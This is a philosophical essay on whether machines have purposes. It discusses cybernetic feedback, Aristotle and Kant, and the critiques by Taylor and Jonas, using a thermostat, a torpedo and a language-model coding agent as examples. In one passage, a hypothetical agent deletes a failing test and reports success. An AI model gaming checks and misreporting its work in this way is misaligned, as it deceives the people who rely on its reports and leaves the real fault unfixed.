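# Do Computers Have Purposes? Relational and Entity-Based Accounts of Goals and Agency

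## What is it for something to have a purpose?

Teleology is the explanation of a thing or its behaviour by an end, goal or purpose, and the word can also mean end-directedness itself. For most of its history, philosophers developed the idea by thinking about plants, animals and people, which they compared with tools and other artefacts. A knife has a purpose, but only because people want to cut things. Self-regulating machines made the comparison more awkward. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called some machines "intrinsically purposeful". The argument over that phrase has since moved on to computers.

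A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room gets colder than that and off when it gets warmer. If someone leaves a window open, the heating runs for longer. The 1943 paper's own example is a target-seeking torpedo. Its sensor picks up a signal from a ship, perhaps the noise of the propellers, and its steering mechanism turns it towards the source, so the torpedo changes course when the ship does.

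The newest case is a software agent built on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more text. Suppose a company asks the agent in plain English to find the fault in the payroll program and get its tests to pass. The software around the model gives it the task, runs the commands the model writes (such as opening a file or running a test), and returns the results to the model as more text. This loop continues until the tests pass or something stops it.

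People will happily say of each of these machines that it has a purpose. They may mean quite different things by it.

### Function, goal and intention

Sometimes the purpose of a thing is its function, or what it is for. A thermostat is for controlling the heating, as a heart is for pumping blood. A function is more than a use that a thing happens to have. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not what noses are for (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Notions in Biology*, 1996). A thing can also have a function and fail at it. A thermostat with a broken sensor, for example, is still for controlling the heating. Most philosophers who write on biological function want a theory to preserve both points, but Robert Cummins, who analyses functions as contributions to what a larger system can do, rejects the demand for an account of malfunction. On his analysis, a heart too damaged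 to circulate enough blood lacks the function of doing so.

A goal is a state that a system tends to reach or keep despite disturbances. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe it as a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Their examples show that something can have a function without having a goal. A clock has a function and moves in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun may serve somebody's purpose, but reaching a goal is not part of how it works, and its owner can fire it at random. A roulette wheel is designed to have no goal, but Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, notes that it still has a function in gambling.

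A homing torpedo has a function and a goal. Its function is to sink ships. It has a goal because it steers towards a ship by negative feedback, in which the gap between the current state and a target state drives action that reduces the gap. A wild cat chasing a mouse has a goal but arguably no function, since a wild cat isn't for anything.

An intention is what somebody has in mind, which can differ from the goal that a system's behaviour tends towards. A navy may intend to sink a particular supply ship while its torpedo homes in on a decoy. The gap can be wider with the software agent. The company wants its staff to receive the right wages, but it wrote down that the tests should pass. Suppose the agent deletes the one test that keeps failing and reports success. Its behaviour tended towards a state in which all the tests pass, and it reached that state, but nobody at the company intended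 this. Whether the agent has intentions of its own is a further question, and it is easy to assume an answer by moving from "the agent has a goal" to "the agent meant to do it" without noticing.

Philosophers dispute how functions and goals depend on each other. Tugby, in *Teleology*, argues that functions ultimately depend on goals. Larry Wright, in an influential formula from the 1970s, defined function without mentioning goals: the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. The thermostat meets both conditions. It is on the wall because thermostats control heating, and the heating is controlled because the thermostat is there.

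### Extrinsic and intrinsic purpose

A purpose is extrinsic when a maker or user gives it to a thing, as people give a knife the purpose of cutting. An intrinsic purpose belongs to the system itself, whatever others want from it. Nahas reads both Aristotle and Kant as using this distinction to separate organisms, which have intrinsic purposes, from artefacts, which have extrinsic ones, though not every scholar reads Aristotle this way. The two philosophers arrive at the distinction differently, and the difference matters for machines.

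In the *Physics*, Aristotle starts from movement and growth. Animals, plants and simple bodies such as earth and fire each have an internal source of motion and rest. A bed or a coat has no such source, except insofar as it is made of wood or some other natural material. Aristotle cites an earlier thinker, Antiphon, who remarked that if you planted a bed and it sprouted, wood would come up, not a bed.

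Aristotle also holds that a natural thing can act for an end without deliberating. Swallows make nests, spiders make webs, and plants send their roots down for nourishment. He argues that a lack of deliberation does not rule out purpose, since art does not deliberate either. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, he says, the wood would turn into a ship by nature.

Aristotle considers the view that useful things in nature can arise without being for an end. On this view, rain falls because vapour cools, and the corn grows as a result, but the rain does not fall in order to make it grow. Similarly, sharp front teeth and broad molars may have come up of necessity, and the animals that happened to have a suitable set survived. Aristotle replies that teeth come up in the same way always or nearly always, whereas coincidences are irregular. Since he holds that such things must be either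 coincidences or for an end, he concludes that they are for an end. Darwin's theory weakens that inference, because natural selection can make useful arrangements regular without anyone or anything having aimed at them. Philosophers still disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, on whether Darwin removed teleology from biology or gave it a new basis.

In the *Physics*, Aristotle describes a small category of artefacts that might include self-moving machines. These artefacts can cause changes in themselves, though not in virtue of what they are. He compares them to a doctor who cures himself, who is both doctor and patient but does not have his medical skill in virtue of being a patient. An Aristotelian verdict on the torpedo therefore depends on whether it steers in virtue of being a torpedo or only because someone has fitted a steering mechanism to a lump of metal. Yet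 later in the same book, Aristotle uses the doctor who cures himself as the best illustration of how nature works.

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguishes a thing's usefulness to other things, which he calls relative or external purposiveness, from the inner purposiveness of an organism. For example, a retreating sea once left large tracts of sand in the north, and pines grow well in sandy soil. The sand was there for the sake of the pines only if the existence of pines is itself a purpose of nature, and observing nature cannot completely settle whether it is.

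Kant sets two conditions for inner purposiveness. First, the parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, which is also true of a watch. Second, the parts must produce one another. A watch does not meet this condition, because one wheel moves another but does not make it. A watch also does not replace missing parts, repair itself or produce other watches. A tree does all of these things in its way. It grows by turning outside matter into its own substance, it generates other trees, and it produces leaves that keep it alive. Repeatedly stripping the leaves kills the tree. Kant therefore defines an organised being as one whose parts are all reciprocally ends and means. Present-day theories take up the same idea under the name of organisational closure, in which the parts that constrain a system's processes produce or maintain one another.

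Kant holds that the concept of a natural purpose is only regulative, meaning that it guides people's study of organisms by a distant analogy with their own purposeful action. It does not establish that purposes are at work in nature. So Kant gives a sharp test for telling an organism from a watch, but does not claim that the organism, as it is in itself, has a purpose.

### Why final causes lost their credit

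Aristotle distinguished four kinds of answer to a "why" question: what a thing is made of, its form, what started the change, and what the thing is for. We give the last kind of answer when we say that a man walks to be healthy. Later philosophers called this a final cause, and several in the seventeenth century opposed its use.

McDonough's *The Heyday of Teleology and Early Modern Philosophy* describes the standard account, in which Descartes and Spinoza are the main figures. Descartes promised to keep final causes out of physics because he thought humans could not know God's ends. Spinoza went further and called final causes "nothing but human fictions". He thought that people judge everything else by their own case because they themselves act for ends. If a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, they ask why the wind was blowing just then and why the man was passing, and keep asking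 until the only answer left is the will of God.

The standard account is too simple. McDonough returned to it in *Not Dead Yet* (2020), which argues that claims of teleology's early death are greatly exaggerated. The paper discusses William Harvey, the physician who described the circulation of the blood. Robert Boyle, a leading mechanical philosopher, thought Harvey's work supported the view that mechanical and teleological explanations are compatible.

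One objection to teleology remained after the theology was dropped. If health explains the walk, and health comes after the walk, then a later event seems to bring about an earlier one. Spinoza complained that final causes reverse the order of nature by treating an effect as a cause. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this implication was the chief reason for teleology's bad name. In 1988 the biologist Ernst Mayr still listed backwards causation among his worries, along with the suspicion that teleology brings in a special life-force, conflicts with mechanistic explanation, and attributes minds to things that have none.

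For people, at least, there is a familiar account of how a future goal can explain present action without the future causing the present. In Kant's example, a house produces rental income, but the idea of that income came first and caused someone to build the house. Something similar is true of the machines. The thermostat's dial is set before the room reaches 20 degrees, the torpedo detects the ship's noise before it reaches the ship, and the agent has the text of its task from the start. But if a present setting, signal or text causes the behaviour, a sceptic can ask what the goal adds to the explanation.

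### Entity-based and relational accounts

On an entity-based account, a thing has a purpose because of what it is in itself. On a relational account, purpose consists in relations among parts, between a system and its surroundings, or between a system and an observer. Nahas draws a similar contrast between Aristotle and Kant. For the Aristotelian, living things, which have souls, are intrinsically purposive by nature. On the common modern reading of Kant, organisms are distinguished by how their parts relate to one another. Tugby defends a present-day entity-based view that treats teleological properties as real and irreducible features of the world. On this view, many cases of goal-directedness rest on powers, roughly the capacities that things have in their own right. The definition of an entity-based account does not restrict it to living things. Whether such an account covers a torpedo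 depends on which powers count and which things have them.

"Relational" covers views that have little in common, and arguments about machines often go wrong by overlooking this. Kant's reciprocal ends and means are relations among the parts within the tree, and he says that organised beings count as purposes of nature "apart from any relation to other things". In the 1943 paper, the goal is a relation between a system and something outside it, as between the torpedo and the ship. In a recent theory by Daniel McShea and colleagues, the relation is also to something outside the system, the larger fields that surround and direct it, as a gradient of gene expression in an embryo directs the cells within it.

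Some accounts of purpose involve a different relation, one to an observer. Rosenblueth and colleagues define purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", a phrase they admit is vague. The reference to interpretation adds an observer to what otherwise looks like a plain description of a machine and its target. Kant's regulative concept also involves an observer, since it concerns how human beings must judge organisms.

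A purpose is a relation, but that doesn't mean it depends on an observer. The distance between the torpedo and the ship is also a relation, and it shrinks whether or not anyone is watching. Making or using something is also different from observing it, even when one person does both. A householder who turns the thermostat's dial changes the temperature it keeps, while a visitor who remarks that it "wants" the room warm changes nothing about it.

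The word "intrinsic" is ambiguous in a related way. It can mean "not given by others", in which sense a knife's purpose is not intrinsic. It can also mean "independent of all relations", which is closer to what philosophers mean by a thing's intrinsic properties. Nahas warns in a footnote that the two usages differ. A purpose can be intrinsic in the first sense and still be relational. Nobody gave the cat the goal of catching the mouse, but the chase requires a relation between the two. Similarly, the tree's purposiveness consists in what its leaves, trunk and roots do for one another, and does not come from a gardener.

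"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) uses "intrinsic" in a way that doesn't fit either meaning comfortably. People built the torpedo to hit ships, and its goal is by definition a correlation with another object. "Intrinsically purposeful" seems to mean that reaching the goal is part of how the machine performs, which isn't true of the gun.

Applied to the three machines, the distinctions come out roughly like this.

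| | Thermostat | Torpedo | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Controlling the heating | Sinking ships | Doing programming tasks |
| Goal | A room at 20 degrees | Contact with the source of the signal | A state in which the tests pass |
| Someone's intention | The householder's, to be comfortable | The navy's, to sink a certain ship | The company's, to pay the right wages |
| Source of extrinsic purpose | Maker and householder | Maker and navy | Developer and company |
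| Intrinsic purpose ("not given by others") | Doubtful on Kant's test: the parts do not produce one another | Disputed; the 1943 paper uses "intrinsic" differently | Disputed; the company sets the task, the model generates the steps |
| What an entity-based account would examine | The device's own power to switch | The torpedo's own power to steer | The capacities of the trained model |
| Relation among parts | Sensor and switch | Sensor and steering | Model, tools and record of the work so far |
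| Relation to surroundings | Device and room | Torpedo and ship | Agent and payroll files |
| Relation to an observer | Someone reads the switching as keeping the room warm | Someone reads the turns as pursuit | Someone reads the commands as an attempt at repair |

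## How did cybernetics turn purpose into feedback?

The 1943 paper grew out of an attempt to shoot down bombers. In September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to volunteer his services. He worked on the problem of where to aim an anti-aircraft gun. *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview about the project (Najafi and Galison, 2003), reports that a shell took up to 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, so a gunner who aimed at the plane's current position would miss.

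The simplest remedy is to assume that the plane will keep flying in a straight line. Wiener (1948) explains in *Cybernetics* that this works until the first shell bursts, after which the pilot will probably zigzag. A pilot who dodged as cleverly as a good poker player bluffs would be very hard to hit, but real pilots have less freedom. Turning too sharply would make them black out or break up the plane. The controls change only the plane's acceleration, which takes time to change its position. And under the strain of combat, people tend to do as they were trained. The plane's recent path therefore gives some information about where it will go next.

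Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device that would use this information. It started each run with no data and built up a statistical description of one pilot's flying, which was not much use for predicting another's. It never predicted more than a couple of seconds ahead, and Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success. But the work got Wiener into the habit of treating pilot and plane as a single system, because from the ground a rocking motion looks the same whether it comes from the pilot, a fault in the aircraft or a gust of wind. He treated the gunner and the gun in the same way.

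Feedback is much older than cybernetics. *The Engineering of Purpose* traces it to a water clock that Ktesibios built in Alexandria in the third century BC, which needed a constant water level in one of its vessels. James Watt's governor of 1788 used spinning metal balls to reduce the steam when an engine ran too fast. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, describes several groups of American engineers who worked on control before the war, each with its own idea of a system, and a wartime committee that brought them together. The title quotes George Philbrick, a member of the committee, who wrote in 1945 that when people track something, the error "serves as datum for its own annihilation". According to Pickering, cybernetics was original in how far it generalised the idea of feedback.

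Wiener's example of the wider idea is picking up a pencil. Hardly anyone knows which muscles this takes. People decide to pick up the pencil, and what remains to be done shrinks from moment to moment. This requires the nervous system to receive information about how much remains. Patients whose syphilis has destroyed the sense of where their limbs are cannot pick up the pencil unless sight or something else makes up for the loss. Wiener and Bigelow knew that machines also go wrong when feedback is excessive, so they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there was an illness in which a patient reaching for something overshoots and swings back and forth uncontrollably. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. Doctors called it purpose tremor and often associated it with injury to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The three men then wrote their paper.

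### Sorting behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin with a method for studying how any object's output relates to its input. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. The method leaves out what the object is made of and how its parts fit together, which they assign to "functional" study. Their use of "functional" has little to do with what things are for. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Since this covers almost everything, they then divide behaviour into kinds.

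Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for its output, even if it took in and stored that energy earlier. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which only steers energy that stays outside it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues class active behaviour as purposeful or random, depending on whether it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They use the roulette wheel, the clock and the gun as counterexamples to the view that all machines are purposeful, and the torpedo as an example of a machine that is. Engineers already called such machines servomechanisms. The human example is lifting a glass of water, where we choose the purpose and the muscles follow. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that physiologists had made so little headway with voluntary action because stimulating the motor areas of the brain triggers the output without a purpose.

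Not all purposeful behaviour involves feedback. In the paper, "feedback" means negative feedback, not the positive kind found in some amplifiers, where part of the output returns and adds to the input. The paper calls purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it is controlled by negative feedback, which is much narrower than the usual meaning. The torpedo's steering is teleological in this sense, but a frog's strike at a fly is not, because the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles.

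Feedback behaviour may also be predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because scent indicates where something is but not when.

Predictions can be first-order, second-order or higher. The cat needs only first-order prediction, because it forecasts one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must forecast the stone's path too. Shooting with a bow or a sling takes a still higher order. The anti-aircraft problem is therefore at least second-order, since both the plane and the shell are moving. Rosenblueth and colleagues speculate, without reporting any experiment, that a rat's or a dog's nervous system cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this may be part of what separates human beings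 from other mammals.

They also admit that they could have sorted behaviour in other ways. They chose this way partly because it applies to both machines and organisms.

### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose a machine measures its distance from a target, called the error, and at each step corrects by k times the error, where k is a fixed number. If the error is now e, the next error is (1 − k)e. If the error starts at 10, its later values depend only on k.

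| k | Successive errors | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | The machine closes in from one side |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | It arrives in one step |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | It overshoots, but settles |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | It swings for ever |
| 2.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3 | The swings grow |

Even when k is 2.2, every correction is towards the target, but it is too big. If the error is 10, the machine moves 22 units, which takes it 12 units past the target, and then moves 26.4 units back. The error shrinks to zero only if k is between 0 and 2.

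Delay can do the same damage. Suppose k is 1, which worked perfectly in the table, but the machine responds to the error from one step earlier. An error that had been steady at 10 then runs 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, and keeps cycling. The machine overshoots because, when it reaches the target, it is still correcting the previous error.

Prediction helps when the target is moving. If the target moves away by 1 unit at every step and k is 0.5, the error settles at 2 instead of reaching zero, because each correction of 1 only makes up for the target's latest move. A machine that adds the target's expected movement to its correction removes this lag. The cat can cut the mouse off because it predicts where the mouse is going, whereas the amoeba only follows a moving source and trails behind it.

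Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the growing swings without numbers. A machine chasing a moving light overshoots, which produces a stronger signal from the other side, so it turns back too hard and overshoots again. They compare this with a patient who has a diseased cerebellum. The patient shows no obvious disorder of movement at rest, but when asked to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the patient makes wider and wider swings as the glass gets closer and spills the water. They found the likeness so vivid that they suggested the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

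Wiener considered the tremor a very significant confirmation of their hypothesis about at least some voluntary activity. It is fairly good evidence, because by his account he and Bigelow worked out the symptom from the behaviour of machines before they knew that the illness existed. But it is a single match with a condition that doctors already recognised, and only in the general shape of a movement. It is also evidence about how the nervous system guides a hand, which is not quite the same as evidence about what a purpose is, since the patient still means to drink. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that in such a case the purpose "will not be fulfilled", so they evidently think the purpose remains when the feedback fails.

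### Doing without a cause in the future

The present error produces the present correction, so no future state acts on the loop. The starting error and k determine the whole sequence, which makes the process as deterministic as the fall of a stone. Yet with a suitable k, it tends towards a particular state and returns to it after a disturbance.

The usual explanation of how feedback gets rid of backward causation is that purposeful behaviour comes from present causes with present effects, acting in a circle. *The Engineering of Purpose* attributes this explanation to the 1943 paper. But Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that purposefulness, as they define it, is "quite independent of causality, initial or final", and they recommend studying purpose while avoiding problems of causality. They treat teleology as the opposite of non-teleology, not of determinism, and a system can be deterministic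 with or without feedback.

Nahas considers three ways to read the remark about causality. It might contrast the circular causation of a feedback loop with ordinary one-way causation, though the remark is about purposefulness in general, which in this classification includes the frog's strike, where there is no feedback loop. It might instead mean that talk of goals describes behaviour without explaining it. This is close to how the biologist Colin Pittendrigh took it when he coined "teleonomy", the term Mayr later tied to programs. Nahas prefers a third reading, in which questions about causes belong to the study of a thing's internal organisation and questions about purpose belong to the study of its behaviour, so asking whether a goal causes behaviour confuses two kinds of inquiry. The paper's last sentence supports this reading, since it links causality to functional relationships and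 teleology to behaviour.

On Nahas's reading, there is a modest answer to the sceptic who asks what the goal adds to the explanation. Someone who is told "It was homing in on the ship" learns that the rudder would have moved differently if the ship had turned the other way, which a record of one run would not reveal. They do not learn what moved the rudder.

### Interpreted or intrinsic?

The phrase "may be interpreted" implies an observer, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the torpedo is "intrinsically purposeful", since that claim appears to leave observers out. Rosenblueth and colleagues see part of the difficulty. They call their definition "operationally largely meaningless", but they defend the concept by appealing to voluntary action, where purpose is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact". This only partly helps, because they base the concept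 on our awareness of acting voluntarily, which is hard to find by comparing outputs with inputs and which the torpedo presumably lacks.

One way to reconcile the two phrases is to treat an interpretation as something an experiment can refute. The torpedo turns to follow the ship when it changes course, whereas a gun keeps pointing where someone aimed it even after the ship leaves its line of fire. This difference holds whatever anyone thinks about the two weapons, which is a reasonable way to read "intrinsically". Rosenblueth and colleagues do not describe such a test, but it suits their method.

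Defining purpose through feedback does not entirely remove the interpreter. When "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" restates its definition of teleological behaviour, it describes the error as the gap between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". Somebody has to choose a final state before there is an error to measure. The torpedo's turns fit "reach the ship" and "reach the source of the noise" equally well until a decoy makes noise away from the ship. An engineer could open the casing to find out what the steering mechanism responds to, but that would be a functional study of the mechanism, not a study of its behaviour. Later critics, among them the philosophers Richard Taylor and Hans Jonas, attacked the definition on related grounds.

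### Does all purposeful behaviour need feedback?

Rosenblueth and colleagues seem to contradict themselves again when they divide purposeful behaviour into a class with feedback and a class without it, then write that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back".

Nahas suggests that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "feedback" in two ways. The paper says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but its next sentence says only that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". The frog sees the fly before it strikes, so a signal from the goal starts the movement, but no further signal adjusts it. The torpedo receives signals from its target all the way. On this reading, all purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal, but only teleological behaviour needs continuous correction.

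That covers the frog's case, but only by using "negative feedback" loosely. In the loop's terms, the frog takes one step with k equal to 1 and never looks again. If the fly moves 2 units after the strike begins, the frog misses by 2 units, and nothing reduces the error.

The proposal works less well for another of the paper's examples, a machine that somebody has set to hit a luminous object although the machine is insensitive to light. No light signal from the object ever guides the machine. If a signal was involved, it went to the person who aimed the machine. The machine looks very much like the gun, which Rosenblueth and colleagues refuse to call intrinsically purposeful, and it is hard to see why the machine should count as intrinsically purposeful if the gun does not.

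Throwing a stone is also a difficult case. The paper lists it under predictive behaviour, a branch of feedback behaviour, but nobody can correct a stone or an anti-aircraft shell in flight. Feedback can guide the thrower's aim before the release, or the gunner's next shot after a miss. So whether the behaviour counts as teleological depends on whether the object under study is the shell, or the gun and gunner over several shots.

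### A relation to the surroundings

The account defines a goal relationally, and its method is also relational because it studies how the object and its surroundings affect each other. It also involves a relation to an observer, which seems unwanted but is never quite removed.

The definition leaves out the relations among a system's parts, which were central for Kant. Rosenblueth and Wiener illustrated the consequence in 1950 with an example quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*. They imagine a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down, and ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being or a mechanism is driving. If only behaviour counts, it makes no difference, whereas an entity-based account would look for one in the driver.

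The 1943 paper treats internal structure as important for some questions. For example, a machine that follows a moving light by predicting its path needs a suitable sensor and a structure that can interpret what the sensor receives. It also lists deep physical differences between organisms, which are made largely of proteins and other colloids, and the machines of the time, which were mostly metal. Nahas therefore takes the comparison between organisms and machines to be an analogy of proportion, in which the torpedo stands to the ship roughly as the cat stands to the mouse. This analogy can hold even if the torpedo and the cat have little else in common. On this reading, purposeful behaviour requires internal organisation, but purpose does not consist in that organisation.

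A relation between an object and its surroundings also requires a boundary between them. The paper starts from an object "relatively abstracted from its surroundings" but gives no rule for drawing that boundary. Wiener drew it around the pilot and the plane together because the gunners could not see inside the cockpit. That was sensible for gunnery, but it would be a poor reason to conclude that the purpose belonged to the pilot and plane together rather than to the pilot.

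### Perry's thermostat

The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had described much of this a quarter of a century earlier, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917). He discussed a class of processes he called compensatory adjustment, in which a disturbance acts on a system in some normal state and the system responds in a way that cancels the effect. If a cold wind cools a house by 3 degrees and the furnace warms it by 3 degrees, the house returns to its original temperature. Perry's mechanical examples were the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

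Perry excluded cases like a candle flame, which recovers its shape after a gust of wind only because the gust has stopped. The flame does nothing to oppose the gust, whereas a house with a furnace and a thermostat acts against the cold while the cold is still there. He also thought it incidental to the mechanism that people had designed it, and he saw no reason why such a mechanism could not have arisen naturally.

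Nahas relates that Perry's colleague Edwin Holt had imagined a simple light-seeking animal at about the same time. With one light-sensitive spot and one fin on the opposite side, it swims in circles. With a second spot and matching fin, it swims towards the light, because whenever it turns too far, light reaches the other spot and turns it back. Wiener had known both men at Harvard and attended their seminars, though Nahas describes the evidence that they influenced cybernetics as limited and circumstantial. The 1943 paper also explains why a feedback loop can break into growing swings, which Perry's article does not. In Perry's formula, the response balances the disturbance, but there is no term for the size or timing of a correction.

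The larger difference is that Perry did not go on to attribute purpose to the thermostat. He allowed that it would not be nonsense to call the temperature on the dial good and an open window bad, but he preferred to keep the language of purpose for behaviour that can itself be modified, and the thermostat's cannot. It responds to each change of temperature according to a constant rule, so the response occurs because of the stimulus. Perry argued that a response occurs because of its result only if the result decides whether the response happens at all.

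## Does feedback leave purpose out?

Wiener's *Cybernetics* gave the 1943 paper an importance that few readers had seen in it at first, describing it as a programme for a large body of experimental work. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, gave this as a reason for examining the paper closely, and he agreed with very little of it.

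### Picking out the goal

Some of his complaints were about definitions. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The paper also defines a goal in terms of a "correlation" with another object, but leaves "correlation" undefined. Taylor took the word in its ordinary loose sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, even a stone that rolls down a hill has a goal, because it ends up in a definite spatial relation to the tree that stops it.

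His main objection was that nobody can pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The torpedo's run also burns fuel, makes a noise and leaves wreckage on the seabed, but we call the collision its goal because we know what torpedoes are for. As Nahas relates the argument, even the ship is not quite the right goal, because people fire torpedoes to destroy ships. But this example helps the other side a little, because the torpedo would steer the same way with a dummy warhead. The goal of destroying the ship does seem to come from the navy, but the goal of reaching the source of the noise fits the steering whatever the navy wants.

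Taylor also imagined a ship towing a torpedo by a rope tied to its nose. When the ship turns, the rope pulls the torpedo round, and if a wave knocks it sideways, the rope pulls it back. The torpedo appears to meet the definition of teleological behaviour, though hardly anyone would say it had a purpose. The 1943 classification can exclude it as passive, since the ship supplies the energy. That reason no longer applies if the torpedo has its own engine and the rope only turns its nose. The cybernetician then has to add that the torpedo must turn itself in response to a signal too weak to turn it by force. This amendment is sensible and fits the real torpedo, since propeller noise does not push a rudder. But it concerns how the torpedo works inside, which the behavioural method was meant to leave out.

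In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied that some of Taylor's objections were merely verbal and that he had not explained what he meant by purpose. Their best argument is the case of a car clearly being steered to run a man down. A bystander can recognise the purpose from the car's movements, even if the windows are too dark to see through, and learning that a mechanism was steering would not change those movements. Rosenblueth and Wiener held that a purpose must be recognisable from the act itself if the concept is to be useful in science.

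This is a good argument about evidence. We recognise other people's purposes largely from what they do, so it would be odd to ignore the same movements when a mechanism produces them. It is weaker as an argument about what a purpose is, because the same evidence can accompany different facts. A driver who only wants to frighten the man will look just like a murderer until the last moment. The description of the case also gives the purpose before the mechanism. Readers probably imagine a murderer at the wheel and then keep the purpose after removing the murderer, which is the kind of borrowing Taylor had complained about.

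In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have given his own account and supplied one. On his account, an agent behaves purposefully when it desires something, believes that a certain behaviour will help bring it about, and behaves that way. The belief and the desire need not be conscious. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor thinks we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about the chair. He also pointed out that agents do not have to watch their own behaviour to know their purposes, since the driver knows whether he means to kill before the car has moved.

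On Taylor's account, the torpedo has no purpose unless it has beliefs and desires. But if a belief can be as slight as the one about the chair, it is not obvious why the torpedo can't believe that the ship is to its left. Taylor could answer that the man's belief is connected to many others. For example, he would have tested the chair if he had noticed a crack in it. That seems right, but it makes the difference between the man and the torpedo look more like one of degree.

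Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, reverses the order of explanation by placing the theory of belief and desire inside a broader theory of goals. He does so because the concepts of belief and desire apply strongly to people and apes, less strongly to monkeys, and less still to animals that have only weaker analogues of them. The broader theory starts from what he calls an instrumental property, which an animal has when a certain movement would get it a certain result in its situation. If it regularly makes whichever movement would get it food, food is one of its goals. Bennett adds beliefs when the animal acts on how things seem to it, which may not be how they are. If he is right, Taylor has mistaken the most sophisticated kind of purpose for the only kind. Torpedoes may still have no goals, but their lack of beliefs would not prove it.

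### Jonas's critique

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied under Martin Heidegger, published *A Critique of Cybernetics* in 1953. Nahas links it to Jonas's lifelong fear of technology's destructive powers, but its arguments do not depend on that fear.

Jonas begins with the idea that a goal is a final condition. Every living thing dies, and an isolated physical system tends towards maximum entropy, roughly a state in which its energy is so evenly spread that nothing more can happen. If being a final condition is enough to make something a goal, death is the goal of life. Rosenblueth and colleagues could reply that organisms do not correct their course towards death. A starving animal that finds food recovers, and nothing then steers it back to starvation. This reply works for behaviour controlled by feedback, but not for their wider definition of purpose, which also has to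 cover behaviour without feedback, such as a frog's strike at a fly.

The clock gives Jonas a neater example. The 1943 paper denies that a clock moves towards a final condition, but a clock that nobody winds runs down and stops. Jonas argues that Rosenblueth and colleagues pass over this final condition because it does not interest people who own clocks. People want the movement from a clock and the end result from a torpedo, and the supposedly neutral description of behaviour reflects those wishes. Feedback again provides part of an answer, since nothing in the clock responds to how far it still has to run, but the "final condition" in the definition adds very little to that answer.

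Jonas then looks for the part of the torpedo that has the purpose. The sensor picks up sound, and the steering gear moves when it receives a current. Neither aims at the ship, any more than the propeller does. So if the torpedo has a purpose, it must belong to the whole and come from the way the parts fit together. In the words Nahas quotes, the purpose would lie in "the receptor plus the effector plus the coupling". Jonas argues against this using the example of a ship's pilot.

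Jonas argues that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose, as a hammer serves a carpenter's. Feedback makes it a better weapon, since the navy no longer has to aim it so carefully, but the purpose is still the navy's. This resembles the distinction between a function and a goal, except that Jonas denies that the torpedo has a goal even when it is homing in on a target.

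Jonas thinks the torpedo lacks need. It can sense and move, but an animal also wants things, because it has to keep taking in food and air to exist. If an animal's processes stop, it dies, while a machine can be switched off and started again a year later. How things turn out therefore matters to the animal, but not to the torpedo, which destroys itself when it hits its target. He concludes that only creatures with needs have goals, an idea that later theories of self-maintenance develop.

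Need explains quite well why some outcomes are good or bad for an animal, but less well why a particular movement has a particular goal. A seedling that can't reach water has a need but may be doing nothing about it, and someone doing a crossword has a goal that meets no obvious need. Jonas could say that need explains why creatures with goals exist at all, and that goals like finishing a crossword come later. That claim is more plausible, but it means that a machine's lack of need doesn't settle whether a particular movement it makes has a goal.

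### The pilot who can walk away

Jonas thinks that when a pilot steers a ship with the help of instruments, the purpose clearly belongs to the pilot, and pilot and ship have not merged "into one purposive whole". In harbour the pilot can leave and take the purpose with him, and the ship then has none. If an automatic steering mechanism replaces him, the instruments, the rudder and the connections between them work much as before. Jonas sees no reason to think that this arrangement creates a purpose after the pilot has gone if it created none while he was aboard.

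The example shows that a steered ship can involve a purpose that the ship's organisation did not create. To show that organisation cannot create a purpose, Jonas would also need to show that the pilot's purpose does not come from how the pilot is organised, but he only assumes this. A cybernetician will say that the purpose leaves the ship with the pilot because his brain, nerves and muscles leave. Engineers can also move a torpedo's guidance unit to another torpedo, where it will home in on ships as before, so the guidance unit would also count as having a purpose if portability were the test.

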